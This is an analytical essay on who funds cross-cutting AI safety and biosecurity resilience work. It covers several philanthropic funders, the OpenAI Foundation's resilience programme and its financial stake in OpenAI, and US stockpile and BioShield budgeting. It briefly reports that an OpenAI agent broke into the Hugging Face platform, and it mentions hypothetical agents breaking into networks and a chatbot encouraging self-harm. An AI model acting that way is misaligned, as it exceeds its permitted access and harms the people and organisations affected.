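Some funders cover several threats without dividing their money among separate teams for each. Halcyon Futures helps start organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. It gives non-profits seed grants of up to $3 million and makes larger investments in companies. It reports that it has helped launch 30 organisations, which later raised $500 million. These totals show that a broad funder can operate at scale, but Halcyon doesn't break them down by field, so they don't show whether it funds much cross-cutting work.

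BlueDot Impact is a better counter-example. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million for work on AI safety and biosecurity, almost all of them that year. Most were very small, and its rapid grants averaged about $3,000. Its newer seed grants pay $20,000 to $200,000 for a new project or organisation, and BlueDot publishes a list of ten projects it would like someone to start, all in biosecurity. The seed grants are a possible source of first funding for the inventor of a better mask, who lost another when the Long-Term Future Fund closed.

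BlueDot also makes it harder to judge Coefficient's Opportunities fund, which gave it the $25.6 million. Some of that general support may have helped BlueDot build the staff and systems it now uses to fund biosecurity projects. A grant for training people can lead, a year or two later, to cross-cutting work that is credited to another organisation.

The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. It takes applications from individuals and young organisations, on subjects that include loss of control, cybersecurity, biological and nuclear weapons, concentration of power, and the gradual effects of AI on how people behave. One of its foundation's earlier grants went to an initiative for AI whistleblowers, who can report a dangerous model whatever the danger is. The fund's team of four is hardly large enough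 to divide by threat, but it is not yet known how broadly it will spend.

Other funders divide their work by region. The Astralis Foundation pools money from over a dozen donors and concentrates on AI safety in Asia and Europe. According to one of its job advertisements, it had mobilised more than $60 million by August 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. So pooled funds in general were not disappearing when the two broad ones closed. Astralis covers only AI, but dividing its work by region gives its staff less reason to favour misalignment over misuse.

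A project can also collect money from several funders without any formal process. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience works on both AI and biosecurity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $565,000 for it in 2025, and Founders Pledge gave it $100,000 in early 2026 for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety policy. The Emerging Challenges Fund had supported it before that. None of these funders had to bear the whole cost, which helps a group whose work appeals to several of them.

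### Missing grants and single labels

All these totals are rough, with errors large enough to matter. The public lists show $240.6 million from Coefficient's AI fund for 2026 up to mid-October, yet Coefficient says it committed $352 million to AI safety in August alone. The public database omits its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. Past entries also change. The Opportunities fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

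Annual totals can also mislead because many grants last several years. BlueDot's $25.6 million grant covers three years but counts entirely towards 2025, when it made up about 30% of the Opportunities fund. Without it, the fund's emphasis on training would look a little weaker.

Adding up different funders' figures can count the same money twice. When BlueDot passes on part of a Coefficient grant to an individual, the money can appear in both organisations' totals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was to go through Founders Pledge, so it could be counted under both the Fund and Founders Pledge. Manifund warns about such overlaps but doesn't think they change the overall picture much. Little itemised data is available for some smaller funders. Manifund's database itemises only 9% of the estimated giving of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities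 Fund, a pooled fund that has made over 150 grants.

The labels are the biggest problem for the claim about cross-cutting work, because databases usually file each grant under one heading. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes $2.32 million for Global Shield to advocate policies on global catastrophic risks in general, which a search for spending on resilience would miss. Conversely, Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025) explains that the money came through a call for work on transformative AI, but files the grant under global catastrophic risks. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient's AI safety spending in 2025 includes the entire Opportunities fund.

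## The OpenAI Foundation's programme for resilience to AI

The OpenAI Foundation is the strongest counter-example to the claim that cross-cutting AI safety work lacks champions, because it gives such work a well-funded one. This non-profit controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and owns 26% of it. In 2026 it made resilience to AI one of its main programmes, with its own head and a share of a $25 billion commitment. But the Foundation has published very little about who gets the money, and its wealth depends on OpenAI, whose technology it wants society to be resilient to.

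### The June 2026 plan

Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company. In October 2025 he announced the reorganisation of OpenAI that gave the Foundation its present wealth. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), he valued its shares at about $130 billion and said it would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone. The following March, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, he named Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, as head of AI resilience. The programme then covered biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on children.

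By June it had a fourth, computer security. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, describes the four roughly as follows:

- **Biology:** keeping dangerous materials and expertise from attackers, spotting outbreaks early, and improving protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, drugs and vaccines.
- **Computer security:** protecting important organisations that can't afford good defences, and preparing for new kinds of attack from more advanced AI.
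- **Model safety:** independent bodies to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and research on alignment.
- **Young people:** independent research on how AI affects their learning, relationships and development.

Zaremba compares AI with fire and electricity, which became reasonably safe only after societies had built hydrants, fire departments, circuit breakers and electrical codes. He writes that OpenAI's early team believed that making AI beneficial depended mainly on technical alignment. The Foundation still calls alignment central but now considers it "only one part of the puzzle". In an interview for *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026), Zaremba pointed out that even OpenAI's safest models wouldn't solve the problem of lost jobs or stop a terrorist from using another developer's model.

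This is close to what advocates of cross-cutting work have been asking for. The biology area prioritizes "pathogen-agnostic" measures, and Taylor's March note covered both natural outbreaks and those that AI makes possible. The argument for resilience also comes from someone who spent over a decade at an AI company, so its appeal isn't limited to people who already worked on pandemics.

### Announced, approved and paid

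The sums attached to the programme differ a great deal in how close they are to being spent.

| Sum | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | AI resilience and life sciences together | Pledged in October 2025, to be spent "in the years ahead" |
| At least $1 billion | All the Foundation's programmes | Planned in March 2026 for the following year |
| Over $130 million | First AI resilience grants | The Foundation was "working to finalize" them in June 2026 |
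| About $7.6 million | All the Foundation's giving in 2024 | Paid |

The $25 billion has no published split between resilience and life sciences. When the Associated Press (2025) reported on the commitment in December, OpenAI hadn't said how quickly it would pay the money out. At $1 billion a year, it would take more than 25 years, because that billion also has to cover jobs and community programmes, which aren't part of the commitment.

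The $130 million figure is firmer, but it covers grants the Foundation had apparently chosen and not yet completed. Manifund found that the Foundation still hadn't published a list of them by 1 November. Manifund expects the Foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, but warns that many of its own figures are best guesses. Nobody outside the Foundation can say how much has reached a laboratory or a research group.

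The Foundation has been more open about its other programmes. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named all 163 non-profits that would share $50 million for community services, local arts and journalism. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) gave examples of the projects behind more than $125 million in funding for scientific datasets. Some resilience grants may be sensitive, since a list of poorly defended water companies would be useful to criminals, but that wouldn't explain the Foundation's silence about research on teenagers.

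The work may also simply be slow. The 2024 grants included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Increasing grants from that level to $130 million requires staff, and Manifund could find only three publicly named staff in AI resilience: Zaremba, Divya Siddarth and Dan Wattendorf. In August the OpenAI Foundation described its whole team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs. Coefficient Giving, which has far more grantmakers, says staff time is its main constraint.

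The Foundation has no application route for AI safety work, so a team that sequences sewage, for example, depends on Zaremba's staff noticing it. A small staff can reasonably prefer to choose its own grantees, and many large funders do. But if a good cross-cutting project gets no funding, it will be hard to tell whether the Foundation rejected it or never heard of it.

Even so, the sums are large for this field. A quarter of the $130 million would give biology about $33 million, half of what Coefficient spent on biosecurity in 2025. The Foundation hasn't published a split, so biology's actual share could be much higher or lower.

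### One programme or four

A resilience programme could still reproduce the division between specialisms that it was supposed to overcome. Zaremba's four areas correspond fairly well to existing specialisms. In July, Zaremba announced Wattendorf as head of bio-resilience, and the Foundation has advertised for a programme officer for model safety. If each lead ranks projects by their benefit to his or her own area, the Foundation will behave like four small, separate funders.

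This won't matter for much of the work. Pathogen detection falls wholly within bio-resilience, so Wattendorf can count its full benefit. Security for a water company also falls wholly within one specialist's area. Specialists have championed such measures well elsewhere, and there is little reason to expect the Foundation's specialists to do worse.

Incident reporting is harder to place. A register of AI incidents could include a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to harm himself, a model that helped with a toxin and an agent that broke into another company's network. The register would be useful to each of Zaremba's areas, but none is the obvious place to send the proposal. Insurance for AI accidents and plans for coordinating a response to them have the same problem. Zaremba's statement mentions industry coordination and public infrastructure as things society needs, but neither has its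 own area.

Three features of the programme make this less likely to go wrong. Zaremba is in charge of all four areas and can move money or approve a shared project himself. The Foundation also recruited a chief of staff, who would keep track of grants, projects and hiring across the team, according to the job advertisement *Chief of Staff, AI Resilience*. The Foundation's job listings, *Open roles*, include a post for securing computing power, whose holder would look for ways to support biosecurity, cybersecurity and model safety. A shared supply of computing power is itself a cross-cutting service, though for grantees and not for the public.

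Zaremba regards AI's effects on jobs as part of resilience, but the Foundation put them in a separate economic programme because the economic transition is so large. According to Heath, that programme came with $250 million, nearly twice the first resilience grants. Most organisations would do the same with a subject that big. As a result, a project such as emergency income support, which would help people through both pandemics and mass unemployment, now belongs fully to neither programme.

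The Foundation's staff clearly understand the general problem. Mahajan and Trefethen say that some datasets of enormous public value may never exist because no individual institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them, which is the same problem as in the three-funder example. They treat this as a reason for the Foundation to pay. But Mahajan and Trefethen work on life sciences, and only the resilience team's grants will show whether and how that team applies the idea.

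### OpenAI's own subsidies

The company also spends on resilience, and its announcements are easy to confuse with the Foundation's. On 3 September 2026 it promised $1 billion for computer security, nearly eight times the Foundation's first resilience grants. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes the commitment as subsidised access to the company's security models, plus training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI gives priority to those with small security budgets, including water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. It wants them to use the full subsidy within six months, starting in the United States.

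The models can read old code, find weaknesses, and write and test repairs. This work is cross-cutting in the same sense as the Foundation's, and it reaches the kind of organisation Zaremba wants the Foundation to help. Unlike the Foundation, the OpenAI company has a public application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, though applying does not guarantee approval.

The programme provides the billion dollars as access to models, not as grants. The figure presumably reflects what OpenAI would charge, and running the models could cost the company much less. A water company can't use credits to hire an engineer or replace a twenty-year-old control system. If its staff are too busy to install the repairs, the credits may help very little, which is probably why the programme includes training.

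The subsidy is also good for business. A week after announcing it, OpenAI offered government defenders its standard security service at half the commercial price and its more specialised tools at full price. Some organisations that try the tools for free will presumably become customers. The timing also helped OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* noted that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had faced scrutiny since its agent broke into the Hugging Face platform in July.

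The biological counterpart is smaller and has no published price. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, from May 2026, offers selected developers sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences research model. They can use it for early detection, screening, epidemic modelling and similar work on threats "whether naturally occurring or synthetic". OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to speed up vaccine development. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two companies are supporting the new British laboratory in the same way, with credits and model access instead of cash.

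Free use of GPT-Rosalind might help a team that sequences sewage analyse its data faster, but the team would still need money for sequencing machines and for people to collect the samples. Adding the company's subsidies to the Foundation's grants would therefore make resilience look much better funded than it is.

### The Foundation's interest in OpenAI

Critics can point out that nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it loses money if the company's value falls. Masks, air filters and secure water systems don't slow AI development, but liability laws, compulsory licences and limits on training might. The Foundation therefore has a reason to prefer the first group even where the second would prevent more harm per dollar.

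Heath also argued that the word "resilience" implies that the advance of AI is inevitable and that society has to withstand it. Zaremba told him, "There is no way to align fire," and said the same of electricity. But the history in Zaremba's own statement is less one-sided. Electricity became safe partly through rules for manufacturers, who had to meet codes and submit their products to independent testing. Fire departments alone would have been a poor substitute for those rules. The programme does include model safety and independent evaluation, so it doesn't rely only on responding to harm.

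If the Foundation pays for early detection and the detectors work, people are safer whatever its motives. A respirator works just as well if the person who paid for it wanted to protect a share price. This is a good argument against asking the Foundation to stop, but it doesn't show that the Foundation picked the best projects. A biased choice among useful projects can still waste a lot of money.

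The harm from the bias depends on what other funders do. If Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient, for example, pay for work on liability laws and other limits on developers, the bias does little harm, because the Foundation's money adds to a part of the field that was short of it. The danger is that other funders withdraw too early. Caleb Parikh treated the arrival of new AI safety funders as a reason to close the Long-Term Future Fund. If biosecurity donors react the same way to a $25 billion pledge, they may leave before the money arrives.

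The conflict is most serious in model safety. An organisation that tests OpenAI's models may find it awkward to depend on a foundation whose wealth falls when the results are bad. The Foundation describes itself as a separate non-profit that operates independently of the company, but the two share a chairman. The Astralis Foundation avoids this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

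Some facts count against the most cynical reading. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. OpenAI also said in August that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, so people with a stake in the company don't always oppose slowing down. Still, a company can end a voluntary slowdown, which it couldn't do if the law required one.

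The Foundation's stake in OpenAI may explain why it champions resilience. In Mancur Olson's terms, the Foundation could be the group member that gains enough from a shared good to pay for all of it. If an AI-assisted attack led to restrictions that took 1% off the value of OpenAI, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion, ten times its first resilience grants. Preventing such an attack could be worth the price for that reason alone. This is a guess about motives, and the Foundation's mission gives it other reasons to act. But if the guess is right, cross-cutting work gained its richest supporter because one organisation had a large financial interest in it, not because specialists learned to count the benefits to each other's fields. Researchers who want to repeat the success would then need to find other organisations with as much to lose.

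### Coefficient Giving's policy on equity

Coefficient has taken nearly the opposite approach to its own investments. On 22 October 2026 it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. According to Manifund, they will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets, so that Coefficient's funding of AI policy stays independent of companies the policy would affect. Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

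The policy should make it easier to support cross-cutting work through companies. A start-up that makes air filters or pathogen sensors may need investment more than a grant, and Coefficient can now invest without profiting if a government later buys the product. Coefficient may still have a small indirect interest, though this is a much weaker incentive than owning the shares. *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (Against Malaria Foundation, 2026) describes Coefficient as a 15-year supporter of the charity. If the shares do well, Coefficient might decide that the charity needs less from it in future and spend the savings elsewhere.

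Coefficient's main donors had already dealt less completely with an older investment. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and in early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle. Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that they wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest" and return any large gains to philanthropy. The couple no longer profit personally from the stake, but their charitable causes still have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

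The OpenAI Foundation couldn't copy the newer policy without giving up most of its money and possibly its control of OpenAI. It could sell some of its shares over time and invest the proceeds elsewhere, which would reduce its financial conflict of interest and make the programme less vulnerable if AI companies lose value. Coefficient can be stricter because most of its money came from Facebook. Future donors may find it harder to be strict, because much of the next wave of AI safety funding is waiting for AI companies to list their shares, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

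## Anthrax vaccine, masks and the United States biodefence budget

A national government can count all the benefits of a shared measure and tax everyone to pay for it, which separate foundations can't do. The United States has kept an emergency medical reserve, the Strategic National Stockpile, since 1999, and it is now meant for any public-health emergency. Its managers prepare mostly for diseases and weapons, but they face a choice similar to that of AI safety funders, between buying products that work against one threat and products that work against many.

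Anthrax vaccine protects against one bacterium, while an N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters fine particles, helps protect the wearer against almost any airborne germ, including new ones. In the decade before COVID-19, the United States bought a great deal of the vaccine for its stockpile and hardly any masks.

### What the stockpile bought

The fullest account is The New York Times' *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an 'Extraordinary Burden' on the U.S.'s Troubled Stockpile* (2021), based on over 40,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 60 people. From 2010 to 2018, the stockpile's budget averaged $560 million a year, and more than 40% of it went to anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions.

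The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar pattern using different records. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) covers $4.8 billion of purchases for the stockpile from 2015 to 2021, excluding emergency COVID-19 money. Nearly $3.5 billion went to products against anthrax and smallpox, and about $6 million, or 0.1%, went to protective equipment such as masks and gowns. GAO's anthrax and smallpox share is higher than the Times' figure partly because it includes drugs as well as vaccines, and purchases from other federal accounts.

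According to the Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent*, the stockpile supplied 85 million N95s during the swine flu epidemic of 2009, and neither the Obama nor the Trump administration replaced them. Officials told GAO that most of the protective equipment in the stockpile before COVID-19 dated from the response to that epidemic, so the government did buy some at the time but little afterwards. In December 2019 the stockpile held 12.6 million N95s, less than four days' worth at the rate officials later used when they set a 90-day pandemic supply at 300 million.

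Officials had considered masks. After the 2009 epidemic, the interagency group that advises on the stockpile ordered a review. The New York Times reports that the review concluded in 2010 that the government couldn't afford to spend so much on one threat. It recommended products with several uses, such as diagnostic tests, ventilators, reusable respirators and vaccine technologies quickly adaptable to a new disease. In 2015 the government approved a plan to buy tens of millions of N95s, but five former officials said the masks kept losing the competition for money. Over the same years Emergent sold the government nearly $1 billion of anthrax vaccine, about ten times what 100 million masks would have cost even at a dollar each.

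The government's own experts had recommended a cross-cutting option that was available to buy. They had counted the benefits that specialists supposedly overlook, but they couldn't get the purchase funded.

### Why the vaccine kept winning

Emergent had a strong financial interest in defending the vaccine budget. It bought the licence for the country's only approved anthrax vaccine in 1998, and the stockpile became the vaccine's biggest and most reliable customer. The price rose from about $3.35 a dose to about $28 by 2010, and the company's gross margin on the vaccine was about 75%. An Emergent vice president told an industry conference in 2016, "I don't have a marketing expense. I have lobbying expense." The company spent an average of $3 million a year on lobbying after 2010, and more than $4 million in 2015, when the stockpile's managers recommended buying less vaccine. The following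 year the government increased its order by $100 million, after Emergent insisted that it needed the sales to stay in business, according to two former officials.

Olson and Wilson described this pattern of lobbying. Mask makers had less to lose, because they also sell to hospitals and builders. The nurses who would need the masks didn't know there was a decision to influence.

Still, lobbying by a company doesn't prove that its product was a bad purchase. Officials gave several other reasons for the spending.

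One explanation for the spending on anthrax vaccine is that officials thought an attack was likely enough to justify it. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, and Thomas Frieden, who ran the CDC under President Obama, said the risk of a serious attack was real. But the target of 75 million doses came from a meeting soon after the attacks, where someone said he couldn't imagine terrorists striking more than three cities at once. Officials assumed that 25 million people would need three doses each, and they meant the total as a rough starting point. By 2012 the intelligence agencies' annual public assessment called a mass biological attack unlikely, and later editions stopped mentioning anthrax but kept warning about pandemics.

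The vaccine also adds little to antibiotics, which the stockpile already holds. Consultants working for the government estimated in 2007 that prompt antibiotics would cut serious illness after a large outdoor attack by more than 80%, and that vaccination would then cut it by only another 4%. They updated the analysis until 2016, with similar results. Emergent replied that the study didn't reflect all the research. Fear of anthrax can justify a large supply of antibiotics and some vaccine for emergency workers, but it doesn't explain well why the government bought so much vaccine.

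Expiry dates explain more of the spending, because the vaccine lasts four years and keeping the stock constant means replacing a quarter of it every year. In 2016 the stockpile had enough vaccine for over 10 million people, or 30 million doses. At $28 a dose, replacing a quarter of them would have cost $210 million a year, close to 40% of the average budget. Maintaining the full 75 million doses would have cost $525 million a year, nearly all of the budget. Once the government had chosen a large stock, most of the spending followed without anyone choosing anthrax over masks again, while reducing the stock required a decision that Emergent could fight.

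Masks expire too. Stockpile officials told GAO that they have no legal authority to sell stock, so they can't sell masks to hospitals shortly before the masks expire and use the money to buy new ones. Doing so would make a large reserve much cheaper to maintain.

A better argument for the vaccine is that almost nobody except the government buys vaccines against rare weapons, so the factory may close if government orders stop. A 2016 review of the stockpile named five products that the government should buy partly to keep production going. One company made four of them, all for anthrax or smallpox, and they accounted for $1.7 billion of purchases between 2015 and 2021. The government had contracted VaxGen to become another supplier of anthrax vaccine, but cancelled the contract in 2006. The Federation of American Scientists noted that VaxGen had by then spent about $175 million of its own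 money, and that no large drug company had bid for the contract because the risk was too great.

Hospitals, on the other hand, can buy their own masks. Officials also say the stockpile was never meant to supply the whole country through a long emergency. A government can reasonably concentrate on products the market won't provide, but it then needs to check that the market provides the others. Most hospitals kept minimal supplies. A hospital that stores extra masks pays for all of them, while some of the benefit goes to the patients and staff of other hospitals, so hospitals have the same free-rider problem as the three funders.

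The stockpile's budget was also tight, which explains why the government left something out, but not why it left out masks. Presidents requested much less than the stockpile needed, and Congress gave it roughly what they requested. An official told GAO that buying the recommended quantity of everything would cost billions of dollars more each year. About a third of recent spending went on storage, transport, staff and other costs besides products.

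The health department reorganised its interagency expert group in 2017, and officials didn't complete the annual reviews that should have guided purchases for 2020 to 2022. They relied on old reviews and their own discretion until the group restarted in February 2022. This may have made matters worse just before the pandemic, but the masks had already been losing out for years.

Many of The New York Times' sources were former officials with an interest in blaming someone else for the shortage. Their account is more convincing because Robert Kadlec, who oversaw the stockpile under President Trump and had once consulted for Emergent, told the paper that he would have bought more N95s and ventilators if he could have spent less on anthrax. Yet his office awarded Emergent about $3 billion in long-term contracts in the months before COVID-19, because he felt he had to keep preparing for bioterrorism.

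The stockpile is therefore weak evidence that dividing responsibility causes neglect, but good evidence for the political half of the claim. Masks had supporters inside the government, but no outside group that would complain every year if the government didn't buy them.

### Project BioShield and the list of official threats

Federal law organises some of the money by threat. Congress passed the Project BioShield Act in 2004 because drug companies have no commercial reason to develop treatments for rare weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains that the law lets the government guarantee a market for products against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents used by terrorists. The original fund was $5.6 billion over ten years.

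A product has to pass several tests before the government can buy it this way:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting other departments, determines that a particular agent is a material threat to the country.
2. The Secretary of Health and Human Services determines that the product is a necessary countermeasure.
3. The product has regulatory approval, has authorisation for emergency use, or looks likely, under the 2014 text of the U.S. Code, to qualify for approval within ten years.
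4. Other agencies and the White House approve the purchase, a condition that HHS, the health department, described for the original fund.

The list contains anthrax, smallpox, botulism, plague, Ebola, Marburg and several others. Such a rule gives companies considering a ten-year project some assurance that the government will still care about the disease at the end, and a public list makes it harder for officials to spend the money on something unrelated. But nobody can list a virus that doesn't exist yet, so the rule makes it hard to justify products whose main value is against unknown diseases.

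The list influences the federal plan for medical countermeasures (drugs, vaccines, tests and equipment for health emergencies). The plan comes from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that now runs the stockpile. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) lists Ebola and Marburg under deliberate biological threats because the official threat determinations drive most of the investment. Every recent outbreak of either disease that ASPR describes, including Ethiopia's first Marburg outbreak, in 2025, was an ordinary public-health emergency. The United States had funded the experimental Marburg vaccine and treatment that Ethiopia used.

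The rule also allows some cross-cutting work, because a product that works against a listed threat can work against others too. BioShield's 2025 budget of about $825 million included $143 million for broad-spectrum antimicrobials and $75 million for "rapid response capabilities". Smallpox vaccine, bought for a disease that no longer exists in nature, proved useful when monkeypox spread in 2022. A team with a cross-cutting drug can therefore sometimes get BioShield money by testing it against anthrax first, but this doesn't help teams that sequence sewage, because they have no such product to sell.

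### Who can move money between agencies

Congress funds each department separately, and a department's head can usually move only limited amounts within it. In 2021, for example, the health department moved $850 million from the stockpile to a programme for migrant children who arrived without their parents, and later replaced the full amount with COVID-19 relief funds. No official below the president can move money from the Defense Department to the health department, and even the president generally needs Congress to agree.

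Agencies have failed to coordinate even when buying the same thing. HeraldNet's *Anthrax shots are going to waste, GAO reports* describes how the defence and health departments each bought Emergent's anthrax vaccine. The military used its doses, but more than 520,000 of the health department's had expired. GAO wanted a single inventory so that soldiers could use older doses before they expired, and warned that the government could otherwise waste $100 million a year.

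A panel of former politicians and officials, now called the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, proposed a national biodefence strategy in 2015. Congress required one the next year, and the White House published it in September 2018. It covered natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks together, much as advocates of cross-cutting work would want. A committee chaired by the health secretary brought together eight departments and agencies, which had to list all their biodefence activities so that the committee could find gaps and overlaps.

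In October 2017 GAO found no mechanism for setting biodefence budget priorities across all agencies. GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) examined whether the new committee provided one. GAO interviewed officials at all eight agencies and found that they didn't know how the committee would make decisions, especially about moving resources between agencies. There was no agreed method for analysing the lists of activities, and no clear rule about who would make or enforce joint decisions. GAO warned that the agencies might fail to move away from "traditional mission stovepipes". The health department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, which included that the agencies write down their methods and responsibilities.

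GAO published these findings in February 2020, when the committee had had little time to prove itself. The Heritage Foundation (2020) noted that GAO expected the 2022 budget to be the first to show the strategy's effects. Some officials also thought that the new process for listing activities could be "transformational". After the pandemic began, GAO found that agencies had written response plans and held joint exercises, which are easier to agree on than budget cuts, but didn't routinely work together to monitor the results.

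The nearest thing to a shared budget is ASPR's multiyear plan. The law requires an update by 15 March every year, but the latest edition came out in July 2026 and the one before it in March 2024. The plan combines the needs of four health department agencies: ASPR, the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. It leaves out the military's countermeasure programmes, the Department of Veterans Affairs' disease surveillance and ASPR's own programme to strengthen medical supply chains.

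The estimates also don't account for competing priorities. Each agency calculated what it would need, and the total for 2025 to 2029 came to $66.9 billion, about twice what the agencies would get if funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026. The estimates are useful for showing Congress the size of the gap, but much less useful for deciding between an air filter and an anthrax drug, because nobody had to give up one to get the other.

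### Paying for threats that aren't on a list

Cross-cutting work has strong support on paper. ASPR's plan lists a need for $22.46 billion over the five years for products and technologies that address many threats, a third of the total, compared with $1.40 billion for anthrax. The category includes sequencing that can identify any pathogen, broad-spectrum antivirals, and vaccine technologies that can be adapted to new diseases. The CDC also plans to look for more pathogens in wastewater.

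The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of ASPR, pays companies to turn promising research into approved products. The table combines BARDA's ordinary development budget with its BioShield purchases.

| BARDA spending on | 2025 budget | 2026 proposal | Stated need for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-agnostic products | $87 million | $43 million | $4,861 million |
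| Ebola, Marburg and related viruses | $296 million | $346 million | $849 million |
| Smallpox | $165 million | $150 million | $163 million |
| Anthrax vaccines | $51 million | $0 | $20 million |

The White House proposed halving the budget for threat-agnostic products in the same period for which ASPR estimated a need more than fifty times as large. Most of the $22.46 billion is also hypothetical. About $6.8 billion is for an NIH pandemic preparedness programme that received nothing in 2025, and another $8.9 billion is BARDA's estimate for the budget line that received $87 million.

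NIH put about $590 million into other threat-agnostic research in 2025, though it warns that its figures overstate the relevant work. Basic research that applies to many threats is therefore better funded than the later stages, where a company has to run trials and build a production line. BARDA says that broad-spectrum antivirals are under-represented among the products in development. Part of the gap may be due to a shortage of candidates ready for trials.

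Anthrax vaccine has lost its old position in BARDA's budget. Some of the cost has moved to the stockpile, which expects to spend $30 million a year replacing Emergent's newer vaccine, a small fraction of what it spent on anthrax vaccine in the 2010s. So a well-organised supplier can eventually lose its hold on a budget, but the freed money doesn't necessarily go to cross-cutting work.

A technical argument also supports continuing to buy products against known threats. Kuiken and Gottron (2023), in *The Strategic National Stockpile*, explain that adaptable vaccine technologies could let the government store less and make what it needs after an outbreak begins. Until someone proves that this works, the stockpile has to hold the products. A manager who ran down the smallpox vaccine in the hope of making more in time would put lives at serious risk.

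The Defense Department made a more deliberate change. It had long developed medical defences against a list of known agents, but by 2023 it had announced that it would put more emphasis on products that work against many agents and on methods for responding quickly to new ones. The department is responsible for its troops whatever makes them ill, so it has a better reason than most agencies to look beyond the list. Cross-cutting work may be better suited to agencies responsible for a group of people than to agencies responsible for a particular hazard.

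The largest recent setback, which was unrelated to lists, came in August 2025, when the health department announced that BARDA would wind down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for making part of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. To target a new virus, developers can change the instructions and keep most of the manufacturing process. The 2010 review had recommended this kind of adaptable technology, and mRNA technology had produced two of the first COVID-19 vaccines.

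The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and said the department would move the money to platforms he considered safer and broader. Many vaccine researchers disagreed, because the COVID-19 vaccines had greatly reduced severe illness and death even when they didn't prevent infection. Kennedy had authority over the whole health department, and he rejected the projects because he doubted that the technology worked, not because their benefits fell outside his remit.

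In July 2026 BARDA was still promising to support next-generation vaccine platforms, and it planned to fund them partly from the budget line that the White House had proposed to halve. When authority is concentrated in one official, that official can fund a cross-cutting measure quickly, but a successor can end it just as quickly if nobody outside the department is strong enough to object.

### Voters and health departments

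Voters could in principle be the constituency for preparedness, since it protects them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether they reward spending on it by comparing federal disaster spending with county votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Counties that received more disaster relief gave more votes to the president's party. Preparedness spending had no such effect, although the paper estimated that each dollar of it reduced future damage by about $15.

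If voters reward only relief, a politician who wants to be re-elected should wait for the disaster and then spend generously. Every taxpayer loses from this, and merging agencies or making them share a budget wouldn't help. Spending on the stockpile closely fits this prediction. The government spent about $6 million of regular funding on protective equipment over seven years, then about $5.5 billion of emergency funding on protective equipment and ventilators in 2020 and 2021.

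A modest effect of preparedness spending on votes would be harder for the study to detect, because preparedness budgets were much smaller than relief budgets. The $15 estimate depends on how long the protection lasts. It also covers floods and storms, which return to the same places often enough for damage to be measured, so it is weak evidence about the return on preparing for a pandemic. The votes may also reflect what people notice more than what they value. People know when they receive a cheque after a flood, but few know whether their county has a good emergency plan.

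Some preparedness spending has a constituency anyway. Since the 2001 attacks the CDC has given Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants to state, local and territorial health departments. The grants pay for planners, laboratories and the ability to distribute medicines, which are useful in an anthrax attack, a hurricane or a pandemic. Every state receives a share, and the health departments' national associations ask Congress for the money each year. Some of the money pays the salaries of particular people in every state, as with the homeland security grants that May and Jochim described.

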